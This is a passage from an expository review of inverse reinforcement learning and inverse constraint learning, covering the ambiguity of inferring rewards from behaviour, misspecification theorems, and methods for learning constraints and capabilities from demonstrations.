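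No pair can therefore be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The intended pair and its opposite also have nearly the same complexity, because inserting two minus signs takes only a few extra lines of code. These results hold in any programming language that can express the basic steps briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the intended pair is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, although there is no settled definition of a reasonable one.

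The degenerate pairs are among the simplest, but nothing so far rules out that the intended pair is equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex. They do not prove this, and they doubt that anyone could state the conjecture formally, since that would require a formal definition of the intended pair, which would more or less solve the whole problem.

Their main reason is that the intended pair has to specify how far the person falls short of her own goals in every situation. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is for her, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because the maximiser never makes a mistake and the minimiser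 makes the same one at every step.

They also argue that which actions count as mistakes depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in a standard puzzle about gambling, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. If the policy settled which actions were mistakes, people would probably agree more. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that derives preferences from behaviour, but haven't found one that works in general.

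### Objections and replies

The conjecture is open to a serious objection. The simplest way to generate a person's behaviour might be to run her actual planner on her actual reward function. The shortest program for the policy would then contain the intended pair. The degenerate pairs also need the policy, so they would require that program plus a few more lines, and a search for the simplest pair would reach the intended one first. Everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with this. Their supporting arguments show that the intended pair is complex and contains information about mistakes, but they don't show that it needs a longer program than human behaviour, which is also complex.

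One reply is that a program for the intended pair must produce both the behaviour and the facts about which parts of it are mistakes. That program must be longer than one that produces only the behaviour, unless some short procedure can extract those facts from the behaviour, and nobody has found such a procedure. But if the shortest program for the behaviour does run a planner on a reward, the procedure exists, and people have not found it because they do not have that program. Neither side can settle the matter by argument. The objection does require human behaviour to have a particular structure, and the shortest program for what a brain does may not divide into a reward and a planner. If it has a dozen parts, someone will have to decide which of them count as the goal.

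A related objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as we might explain behaviour by applying a planner to a reward. They too could construct a degenerate pair, with a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and lists everything that ever happens. The usual reply is that physicists want to predict events, and Occam's razor can work just as well for predicting what a person will do. Splitting that person's behaviour into a planner and a reward is a further step, which remains to be done even when the predictions are perfect.

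This reply is only partly convincing, since physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need the right laws as well as the right list of events. In practice, though, a physicist can test a law by setting up new initial conditions, while a psychologist cannot install a new reward function in a person to see what her planner does with it. The psychologist can pay her to complete a task, but then he has to assume that she wants the money.

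The opposite pair is the weaker part of the case. If every extra bit of program halves a theory's prior probability, two minus signs that add 20 bits make it about a million times less likely. The prior can therefore strongly favour the version without the minus signs even when the two have "nearly the same complexity". This is useful only if the intended pair is also simpler than all its other rivals.

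Other measures of simplicity seem to do no better. One proposal is to count running time as well as length, which would penalise the greedy planner because it has to run the whole policy once for each available action to find the one with a reward of 1. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the indifferent pair takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. They also sketch a planner that detects when a reward function is only a wrapper around a policy and then runs the policy just once, though this works only if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Another proposal is to limit the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, but the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the reward and the planner to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid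 that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the other half.

A designer could also ban the degenerate pairs, which takes very little information. But slightly modified versions would take their place, and a designer who kept banning those would end up describing the intended pair by hand.

Fairly weak assumptions about people may still be enough to settle the split, as Armstrong and Mindermann hope. They note that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable wish or a reasonable way to pursue it.

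One way to add such information is to look inside the agent. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her estimated chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

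### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the observer knows the planner. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have worked out how much. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and later papers, they study the three planners that most IRL algorithms assume. The first always takes an optimal action. The second is the Boltzmann model. The third, maximum causal entropy, gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, so it tends to avoid plans that a single slip would ruin. For example, such an agent may prefer a slow direct train to a faster route with tight connections.

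Three changes to a reward function never alter how it ranks policies in a given environment. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is *potential shaping*, which replaces r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and Φ assigns any number to each state. This pays the agent for entering a state and charges it the same amount, after discounting, for leaving. The last is *redistribution*, which changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

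| Assumed planner | Reward functions it cannot tell apart | Errors about the planner that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | Any that make the same actions best in every state | None |
| Boltzmann | Those that differ by shaping or redistribution | A wrong β; for finding the best policies, also many other errors |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those that differ by shaping or redistribution | A wrong weight on variety |

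The remaining ambiguity therefore does not affect the ranking of policies with the second and third planners, but it can with the first. If the woman on her way to the café always goes through the park, an observer learns that this is the best route, but not whether she would rather go by road or along the canal if the park were closed.

The last column covers cases where the planner differs from the one the algorithm assumes. A wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred values. If the true β is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, it will double every difference in value but still rank every policy correctly.

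The Boltzmann model also tolerates a wide range of other errors if the algorithm only has to find the best policies. Skalse and Abate show that this holds for any planner that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. Suppose the woman goes through the park on 50% of days, by road on 40% and along the canal on 10%, although she slightly prefers the canal to the road. The algorithm will rank the road above the canal, but it will still correctly choose the park.

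This is an advantage over assuming people always choose the best action, and it may help explain why the Boltzmann model works well in many applications. But the advantage does not extend to the limits in the kitchen and at the park gate. A person who cannot reach the high cup never takes it, and one who puts off her work until the last day takes the wrong action most of the time.

Even ambiguity that is harmless in the original environment can become harmful when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it causes no problem if a system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but that the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one. Shaping depends on the discount factor and redistribution depends on the dynamics, so a change to the reward that preserved the ranking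 of policies under the old discount factor and dynamics may alter it under new ones. Changing only the starting point is safe, but a machine that is stronger or steadier than the person it watched faces different dynamics from hers, even in the same kitchen.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

An algorithm can also assume the right planner but the wrong dynamics. Suppose the woman has a weak knee and falls on the park steps on one walk in four. Reaching the café through the park is worth 4 to her, a walk that ends in a fall is worth −8, and going by road is worth 2. The park is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−8) = 1 on average, so with β = 1 she chooses it about 27% of the time.

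An algorithm that assumes she never falls will correctly infer from the 27% that the park is worth 1 less to her than the road. If it sets the road at 2, it will give a successful walk through the park a reward of 1 instead of 4, mistaking the effect of her knee for a dislike of the park. A robot that never falls would go by road if it were sent for coffee with this reward function. The algorithm also can't learn the reward for falling, because it gives falls a probability of zero, so any value would fit the data equally well.

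Now suppose the algorithm is nearly right, and assumes that she falls on one walk in five. It needs a reward for arriving and a reward for falling that average 1 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Many combinations will do:

| Reward for arriving | Reward for falling | Value of the park if she falls 1 time in 5 | Value if she falls 1 time in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −11 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
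| −19 | 81 | 1 | 6 |
| 41 | −159 | 1 | −9 |

The algorithm cannot distinguish between the rows because the third column has the same value in each. When calculated with the true rate of falls, the park's value could be almost anything. In the third row, the park is worth more than the road, so a system that used this reward would send her through the park because the reward treats a fall as a good outcome.

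The table follows a general argument in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). If an action has two possible outcomes and the algorithm is even slightly wrong about their probabilities, one can choose rewards that match the data under the assumed probabilities but give the action any value under the true ones. Skalse and Abate also describe a slippery floor, on which an agent that steps right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each of these moves average 1, and so do rewards of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a floor that is not slippery, stepping right always moves the agent straight right, so the first reward function favours the step and the second penalises it.

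Discounting has a similar effect through potential shaping. Suppose an algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the true one is 0.98. Now add a reward of 990 for entering the park and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Under the assumed discount factor, the penalty is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 on entry, so it cancels the reward and the addition makes no difference to her behaviour. Under the true one, the penalty is worth 980, so entering the park gains a net 10 units, far more than the difference between the routes. Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would be modest.

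### How large the error can be

To compare such errors, Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. It is 0 when two functions rank policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means roughly that the functions are unrelated, and is typical of a pair chosen at random. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function instead of the other will lose little reward, and a large one means that in some case it will lose a lot.

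If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, there is provably no guarantee that the distance between the learned reward and the true one is below 0.5, unless actions in the environment never affect what happens next. The same is true of any error in the assumed dynamics, even about a single action in a single state. Both results hold for all three standard planners, and probably for most others that anyone would want to use.

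Small errors in the observed policy can do even more damage. With the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small error rules out any guarantee below 1. This is partly because opposite preferences can produce nearly the same behaviour. With β = 1, someone who prefers the park to the road by 0.01 units takes the park on 50.25% of days. If she preferred the road by the same amount, she would still take the park on 49.75% of days. An observer whose figures are off by half a percentage point could therefore infer the wrong preference.

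The guarantee still fails if the algorithm considers only reward functions of a reasonable size, on the grounds that such a faint preference hardly matters. Potential shaping can make a reward function as large as one likes without affecting behaviour, so a large function can still contain a faint preference.

Skalse and Abate's later theorems show that nearly correct dynamics and discounting do not always lead to a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. The theorems describe the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee. Nobody would expect the bad rewards in the examples above, where a woman values a fall at 81 or receives 990 units for entering a park. Given in advance that arriving was worth 4, the algorithm would infer that a fall was worth −11 instead of −8, an error in proportion to the mistake about her knee.

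Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could remove the worst cases, as long as the true reward function is still among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and others, who found that a wrong model of the planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Good models therefore probably often give good results in practice, but those results come partly from the designer's assumptions about which rewards are plausible.

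### What a method has to assume

A method that learns from behaviour therefore has to assume something about the reward, the limits or the planner. In the kitchen, an observer who knows how far the person can reach, and that she usually takes the cup she likes best, can infer her taste from her choices. If he knows that she prefers the high cup but sees her take the low one 20 times, he can infer that something is stopping her. If he knows neither her reach nor her taste, he can learn both by bringing in a stool, as long as he assumes that the stool doesn't change her taste.

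Each of these assumptions could be false. The observer has to support his with evidence other than her choices, such as measurements of the shelf and her arm.

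## Learning constraints separately from the reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) normally takes the agent's goal as given and infers what she could not or would not do, whereas ordinary IRL normally takes her options as given and infers what she wanted. Liu and colleagues list autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics among the applications of ICRL. In such fields the goal is often easy to state, such as reaching a destination quickly, while the rules and limits that shape good performance are hard to write down.

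### Explaining a detour

Most ICRL algorithms follow the same steps:

1. Assume a reward function.
2. Work out how an agent with that reward and no constraints would behave.
3. Compare this with the demonstrations, and look for places that the unconstrained agent would often visit but the demonstrator never does.
4. Forbid the place that best explains the difference.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the predicted behaviour is close enough to the demonstrations.

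Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these steps into a calculation. They start with a deliberately broad model of what is possible. A model of cars in general might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s² because of its engine. The algorithm represents both limits by removing options from the model, so its output does not distinguish a rule from a physical limit.

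They then apply the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories, such as complete walks to the café. If C is a set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ respects C, and 0 if it does not

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory that respects C. The reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so a change to C can improve the fit only by making Z(C) smaller. The best set of constraints therefore rules out as much as possible of what an unconstrained agent would have done, without ruling out anything the demonstrator did.

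Suppose four routes lead to the café: through the park (worth 4), along the canal (3), by road (2), and the long way round by the station (−2). The woman always goes by road. An unconstrained agent with these rewards would do so on only 9% of days. Forbidding the park raises this to 27%, which is more than forbidding any other single route would achieve, so the algorithm forbids the park first and then repeats the comparison:

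| Forbidden routes | Predicted probability of the road | Improvement from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | |
| Park | 26.8% | 1.09 |
| Park and canal | 98.2% | 1.30 |
| Park, canal and station | 100% | 0.02 |

The last column shows the increase in the natural logarithm of the road's probability. In this example, it equals the fall in KL divergence, which Scobee and Sastry use to measure the gap between predicted and observed trajectories. They stop adding constraints when the improvement drops below a threshold, set at 0.1 in their main experiments. With that threshold, the algorithm would forbid the park and the canal but not the station route, because an unconstrained agent would rarely go by the station anyway.

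This answer is only as accurate as the assumed reward. If the woman takes the road because she likes the shop windows, but the designer left them out of the reward, the algorithm will still infer that the park and the canal are forbidden. It will have mistaken a preference for a constraint, which is the reverse of absorbing a constraint into the reward.

### Why the algorithm prefers few constraints

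Forbidding the station route in the example still improved the fit slightly. In general, if an algorithm can forbid any combination of states and actions, it always gets the best fit by forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do. Those constraints would reproduce her walks perfectly, but a robot following them would have no permitted route if the road flooded.

Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to avoid this. A designer could supply a library of plausible constraints, but this requires knowledge of the system. The algorithm could subtract a penalty for the size of the set, but each additional candidate doubles the number of possible sets, so comparing them all soon becomes impractical. They choose the third way, adding one small constraint at a time and stopping early. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but after i steps it has ruled out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i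 of the probability that the best set of i constraints would have ruled out. That fraction is 75% after two steps and never falls below about 63%.

They tested the algorithm on a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it found were all real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so the agent had almost no reason to make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm fitted the data closely, but many of its constraints were false.

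In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first used IRL to learn the volunteers' reward from walks across the empty floor, then treated that reward as known once the obstacle was in place. The algorithm found the obstacle, although it missed some of its cells and marked three cells outside it. Where a designer can watch people before and after a limit appears, learning the reward from their earlier behaviour is better than guessing it. This requires only that the people's aims stay the same.

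The method also requires every demonstration to respect every constraint. If the woman once cut through the park, the algorithm could not learn a constraint against doing so, even if she avoided the park on all other days.

### Neural constraints

In 2021, Malik, Anwar, Aghasi and Ahmed extended ICRL to continuous problems, such as controlling a robot's joints, where it is impossible to list every trajectory. They replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network. As Hugessen and colleagues describe it, the network is a classifier that gives each state and action a cost within a fixed positive range. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the known reward while respecting these costs. The network then learns to assign higher costs where the policy goes but the demonstrator does not, and the two steps repeat. Malik and colleagues also add a term that discourages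 high costs, which serves much the same purpose as stopping the greedy search early.

In symbols, the algorithm solves

max over c and λ > 0 of min over π of { J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) }

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, c is the learned cost, λ is its weight, and J(π, f) is the total of f that policy π can expect to collect. The inner search looks for a policy that scores better than the demonstrator's. The outer searches look for costs and a weight under which no policy does.

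### Does the constraint need to be separate?

Hugessen and colleagues' reduction to ordinary IRL folds λ into the cost function, which leaves two searches:

max over c of min over π of { J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c) }

The network must therefore be able to scale its costs by any positive number. A classifier with outputs between 0 and 1 cannot do this, so Hugessen and colleagues use a network whose outputs have no upper limit. They acknowledge that this gives up some theoretical guarantees, which require a bounded set of cost functions. But they point out that large neural networks rarely meet the conditions for those guarantees.

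Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which most of the constraints keep a robot out of part of its track. With several practical adjustments, the simpler method earned more reward before its first violation than Malik's method on all four summary statistics. It also violated the constraints less often on three of the four. The results varied considerably between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so removing the search may not explain all of the improvement. Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that their approach is always better.

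A follow-up, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applies the method to small robot cars, with speed as the known reward and staying in the right-hand lane as the constraint. In simulation, cars trained by ordinary IRL, with no known reward, mostly stayed in their lane but barely moved, as did cars trained on a hand-designed reward. Cars rewarded for speed alone drove well but strayed out of the lane. With the learned constraint added to the speed reward, cars kept moving and, on the larger of two tracks, spent nearly twice as long in the correct lane as with speed alone. In this case, supplying the reward made the constraint much easier to learn. One trained policy also managed a few turns on a physical track.

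Yue and colleagues agree that penalties are cheaper to learn. For an accuracy of ε in a problem with S states and A actions, they prove these upper limits on the number of samples, ignoring logarithmic terms:

| What the algorithm learns | Samples needed, at most |
|---|---|
| A correction to the reward | 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| A separate constraint | γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |

Here R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The main difference is a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The number σ also grows when some alternative is only slightly better or worse than what the demonstrator did. These are upper limits, so the real gap could be smaller.

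Learning a separate constraint takes extra samples because the algorithm has to estimate whether each action the demonstrator rejected would have earned her more reward. If it would have, as with the park and the canal, something must have stopped her, and the algorithm assigns the action a cost. If it would have earned no more, as with the station route, her choice needs no further explanation. A correction to the reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it only has to make her own choices score highest.

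Yue and colleagues argue that this drawback is worth accepting because penalties can fail in a new environment. In their tests, however, they carry the learned correction over as a fixed penalty. Hugessen and colleagues reply, in effect, that designers don't have to use the correction that way. The learned cost is the constraint multiplied by an unknown number, so a designer can impose it as a constraint in the new task and search for a new weight. In the earlier example of the short route and the detour, a rule against entering any penalised state would keep the agent on the detour no matter how little the detour was worth.

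This reply is sound if the learned cost is positive in forbidden states and zero everywhere else. Yue and colleagues' definition of a valid correction doesn't guarantee that. A bonus for the detour would explain the agent's behaviour as well as a penalty on the short route, but it couldn't be converted into a list of forbidden states. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by pushing the learned cost to be positive, so that it can only discourage. But a positive cost can still fall on a permitted state, and turning that cost into a prohibition makes the error worse.

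Penalties can also fail when the environment stays the same. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that in some constrained problems, every reward that IRL could infer allows an optimal policy that breaks the constraint. For example, the woman who may trample the flowers on one walk in ten values the path at 4 and the short cut at 4.5. A penalty of 0.5 for trampling makes the two equal, so her mixture of them is optimal. But trampling the flowers every day is also optimal under this reward, so a machine that learned it could break her limit.

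The same work proves that there may be no single penalty that works for two tasks, even when both rewards are known. When snow reduced the value of the path to 3, the penalty that made the two routes equal rose to 1.5. The machine would trample the flowers on every snowy day if the penalty were 0.5, and would never trample them on a clear day if it were 1.5. An assumption of noisy choice would break the tie on clear days, but the right penalty would still depend on the snow. An explicit limit of trampling the flowers on one walk in ten covers both cases.

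A separate constraint therefore has a real advantage, but Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee covers only actions that would have earned more than the permitted ones in both the old environment and the new. Suppose a private yard lies beside the station. The woman never had a reason to cross it, so her walks gave the algorithm no reason to forbid it. If the café moved to the far side of the yard, a robot with the learned constraint might walk straight through it.

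Yue and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much reward a system loses by using an imperfect constraint in a new environment. The bound holds if the true constraint has not changed and the agent visits every permitted state at least occasionally. It grows with the error in the learned cost and with the difference between the old and new dynamics.

### Backward reachable tubes

Dynamics also affect what the algorithm learns. Qadri and colleagues found that a learned constraint tends to cover every state from which failure is inevitable, a set known as a backward reachable tube. For example, a car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², that is 25 metres, so for a car heading towards a wall at this speed, the tube includes every position less than 25 metres from the wall.

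In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) give the conditions under which the learned constraint is exactly this tube. The algorithm must be ideal, and the demonstrator must either behave with maximum entropy or carry out several tasks under the same constraint.

A driver who never crashes never enters the tube, because from there she could not avoid crashing. Outside the tube she always has a safe way to continue, so if her behaviour is varied enough, she will eventually visit every state there, and the states she never visits will be exactly those in the tube. If her behaviour is less varied, the learned constraint will also include safe states that she happened not to visit.

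Yang and Sibai used a learned constraint of this kind to label states as safe or unsafe, then trained a safety filter that overrides dangerous commands. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, the filter worked about as well as one trained with the correct labels. This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it directly.

A constraint learned from the car above would forbid being within 25 metres of the wall at 20 m/s. A car with weaker brakes, where a = 5, needs 40 metres to stop, so the constraint would allow it to be 30 metres away, where a crash is already certain. A car with a = 10 needs only 20 metres, so the constraint would forbid it from being between 20 and 25 metres away, where it could still stop. The learned constraint combines the rule against hitting the wall, which applies to every car, with the braking power of one particular car.

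In principle, a designer could store only the wall and recalculate the tube for each car. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does something similar on a grid. When it forbids a state, it uses the known dynamics to forbid any action that is certain to lead there, then any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions left, and so on. But the wall is hard to recover from the demonstrations, because the wall alone produces the same tube as the wall plus a strip of road just in front of it. A driver who stays out of the tube behaves identically in both cases.

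### Learning the reward and the constraints together

Nearly all of these methods need to know the reward. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang and colleagues (2023) specify only what kinds of reward the task could have. Their method learns one overall reward and then divides it into a task reward and a set of constraints that apply to any task. Many divisions add up to the same overall reward, so they choose the one that makes a policy based on the task reward differ as much as possible from a policy based on the constraints.

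The designer uses this criterion in place of knowing the reward, and it could be wrong. If the designer lets the task reward depend only on walking time, the method has to represent the woman's liking for shop windows as a constraint, and will apply it to her other errands as though it were a rule.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use differences between people. Drivers may prefer fast routes or scenic ones, but they all face the same speed limits. Their method, MOCI, assumes that each demonstrator belongs to one of a fixed number of types, that each type weighs the features of the environment differently, and that the constraints are the same for everyone. It repeats three steps:

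1. Estimate how likely it is that each trajectory came from each type.
2. Adjust each type's weights to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Search greedily through the states that nobody visited, and forbid those that improve the fit by more than a threshold.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on a 6×6 grid with 20 trajectories, ten from a simulated expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Neither expert could enter water. They shuffled the trajectories and removed the labels. MOCI correctly found that one expert favoured grass and the other rocks, and it marked the water as forbidden.

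MOCI also gave water a negative weight in both experts' rewards. Shah and colleagues count this as correct, but the trajectories cannot support that conclusion. An expert who cannot enter water will stay out of it whether or not she likes it, just as the person in the kitchen will leave the high cup whatever she thinks of it. MOCI has recorded the limit twice, as a constraint and as a dislike. If a designer later removed the constraint, perhaps for a robot that could swim, the reward would still penalise water.

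On a 5×5 grid, the mean squared error of MOCI's constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a method descended from Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for Malik's. This comparison favours MOCI, because the other two methods expect a single kind of demonstrator. But allowing for two types does not seem to be what made the difference. Over 50 repetitions, Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with a version that assumed one type:

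| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of marked cells that were really forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Share of forbidden cells that were marked | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between repetitions. Two types may matter more where preferences conflict more sharply, but in this test the method found the water almost as well without them.

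### False constraints where nobody went

About one in eight of the cells that MOCI marked as forbidden were open. In the 6×6 grid, these included an ordinary cell near the top right corner that neither expert had visited. The experts started in the top left corner and finished in the bottom right, so a route along the top edge and down the right side would have been as short as any other. The model therefore probably gave that route some probability, and forbidding a cell on it improved the fit. The experts may have missed that cell only because the terrain was better elsewhere.

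How often this happens depends on the threshold, which the demonstrations do not determine. Shah and colleagues cite a workable range of 0.01 to 2. With the same walks in the café example, a threshold of 0.01 would forbid the park, the canal and the station route, while a threshold of 0.1 would forbid only the park and the canal. A threshold of 2 would forbid nothing, since the first step improves the fit by only 1.09.

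More demonstrations can help. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the rate of false constraints fell as the number of trajectories grew, and rose slightly when they enlarged the grid but kept the number of trajectories at 20. But more walks to the same café will not help with the station, because they do not take the woman past it.

Observing the woman on a different errand might help separate her constraints from her goals. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) learn one constraint from several tasks, each with its own known reward. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The algorithm looks for a single cost function that is low wherever the demonstrators went in any task, and high where policies trained only for the rewards would go. If the woman catches a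 train one day, the station cannot be off limits. If she also walks around the park on her way to the library, even though cutting through would be quicker, it becomes more likely that the park gate is locked. Kim and colleagues prove guarantees on the safety and performance of the resulting policy even when the demonstrator is not optimal.

They also describe a more cautious approach, which treats everything unseen as unsafe and lets a machine only mix trajectories that people have demonstrated. This approach needs no threshold, but it accepts false constraints for the sake of safety. That may suit a robot working beside people, but it suits a stronger or better-equipped machine less well, because nobody has demonstrated many of the useful things such a machine could do.

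### Learning without unsafe data

Most neural ICRL algorithms learn where the constraint lies by training policies that break it. This is harmless in a simulator, but may not be on a real robot. Some methods learn from stored data instead, but the data usually include behaviour that may have been unsafe to record. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations and a known reward.

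Their method first learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. It then takes short stretches of the demonstrator's behaviour, changes her actions slightly, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If an altered sequence would have earned more reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour, without the robot ever having to carry it out.

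The justification is a short proof. Suppose the demonstrator's behaviour was the best possible within the constraint and the predictions are exact. If every step of the better sequence were permitted, she could have followed it, continued as well as possible, and received more reward than she did. So at least one step must break the constraint. The proof does not show which step, and the method trains the network to raise the average cost of the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues found that a large share of the states in these sequences were in fact forbidden.

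The method also applies a standard set of conditions for a constrained optimum to the demonstrations themselves. If a small step to the left would shorten the woman's walk and she doesn't take it, she must already be at the boundary of a constraint. These conditions help locate that boundary, and the altered sequences show what lies beyond it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation against ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from stored data. In four mazes, they measured the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.707 for their method and 0.425 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%, although it used only 50,000 recorded steps of safe behaviour, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps from other policies. One robot still broke the constraint on about 15 steps in every 1,000,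 compared with 82 for ICSDICE.

Most of the remaining weaknesses come from the method's assumptions. The learned dynamics become less reliable further from the demonstrations, where the altered sequences go. The method also depends on the demonstrator being close to optimal. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues knew that the constraint was a wall and had to learn only its position and the robot's dynamics. They placed the wall at −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, when the true position was −3 for both. They link the larger error to demonstrations that fitted the conditions for an optimum less well.

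People's behaviour is often much further from optimal than these robots' was. If the woman never worked out that the path behind the pond comes out beside the café, an altered walk along that path would score higher than the walk she took, and the method would wrongly mark the open path as forbidden.

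## Inferring what the agent was able to do

A robot sent to fetch the woman's coffee would have to respect a locked park gate, which stops everyone, but could ignore her bad knee, which limits only her. Most of the constraint-learning algorithms in the last section record both limits in the same way, as places where she never went. To tell them apart, a learner has to estimate the agent's *capability*, the set of actions that this particular agent can carry out.

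### How people infer cost and desire

People seem to make such estimates all the time. In 2016 Jara-Ettinger and others described the reasoning as a *naive utility calculus*, naive because people do it without any training. An observer assumes that other people choose whatever gives them the highest utility, where

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the actions that lead to it

The observer then infers both terms together. If someone leaves a cup on a high shelf, either she doesn't much want it or it is hard for her to reach. If she drags a chair across the kitchen to get it, she must want it more than she minds the trouble.

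Infants who cannot yet speak appear to make a similar inference. Shari Liu and others reported in 2017 that they work out which of two things an agent prefers from the effort it is willing to spend on each. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tests whether computer programs can do the same, using animations modelled on these experiments. In one set, an agent climbs over a medium obstacle to reach its favourite object but gives up when the obstacle is very high. It climbs over a low obstacle to reach another object but gives up at the medium one. The two objects then appear together for the first time, behind equal obstacles or none. An observer who has followed the agent's efforts should be surprised if it doesn't go to its favourite.

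Suppose crossing the low, medium and high obstacles takes the agent 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. Its favourite object must then be worth between 2 and 3 units, and the other between 1 and 2. The upper limit for the favourite is doubtful, because the agent may have been unable to climb the high obstacle at all, in which case the object could be worth any amount above 2. We can still tell which object it prefers, because it crossed the medium obstacle for one and refused to cross it for the other. Since it was able to cross, its refusal shows how little it valued the other object. An observer could not make this comparison for the person in the kitchen, because she never took anything from the high shelf.

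Adults who watched the animations rated the endings designed to be surprising as more surprising, on average, than the others. Shu and colleagues also tested two programs. A neural network trained on example scenes did reasonably well on similar ones but had trouble with new physical layouts. A program with built-in models of planning and physics handled new layouts better. Because it already had a model of how agents choose and how obstacles affect them, it only had to infer the particular agent's rewards and costs.

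### Watching a partner with unknown limits

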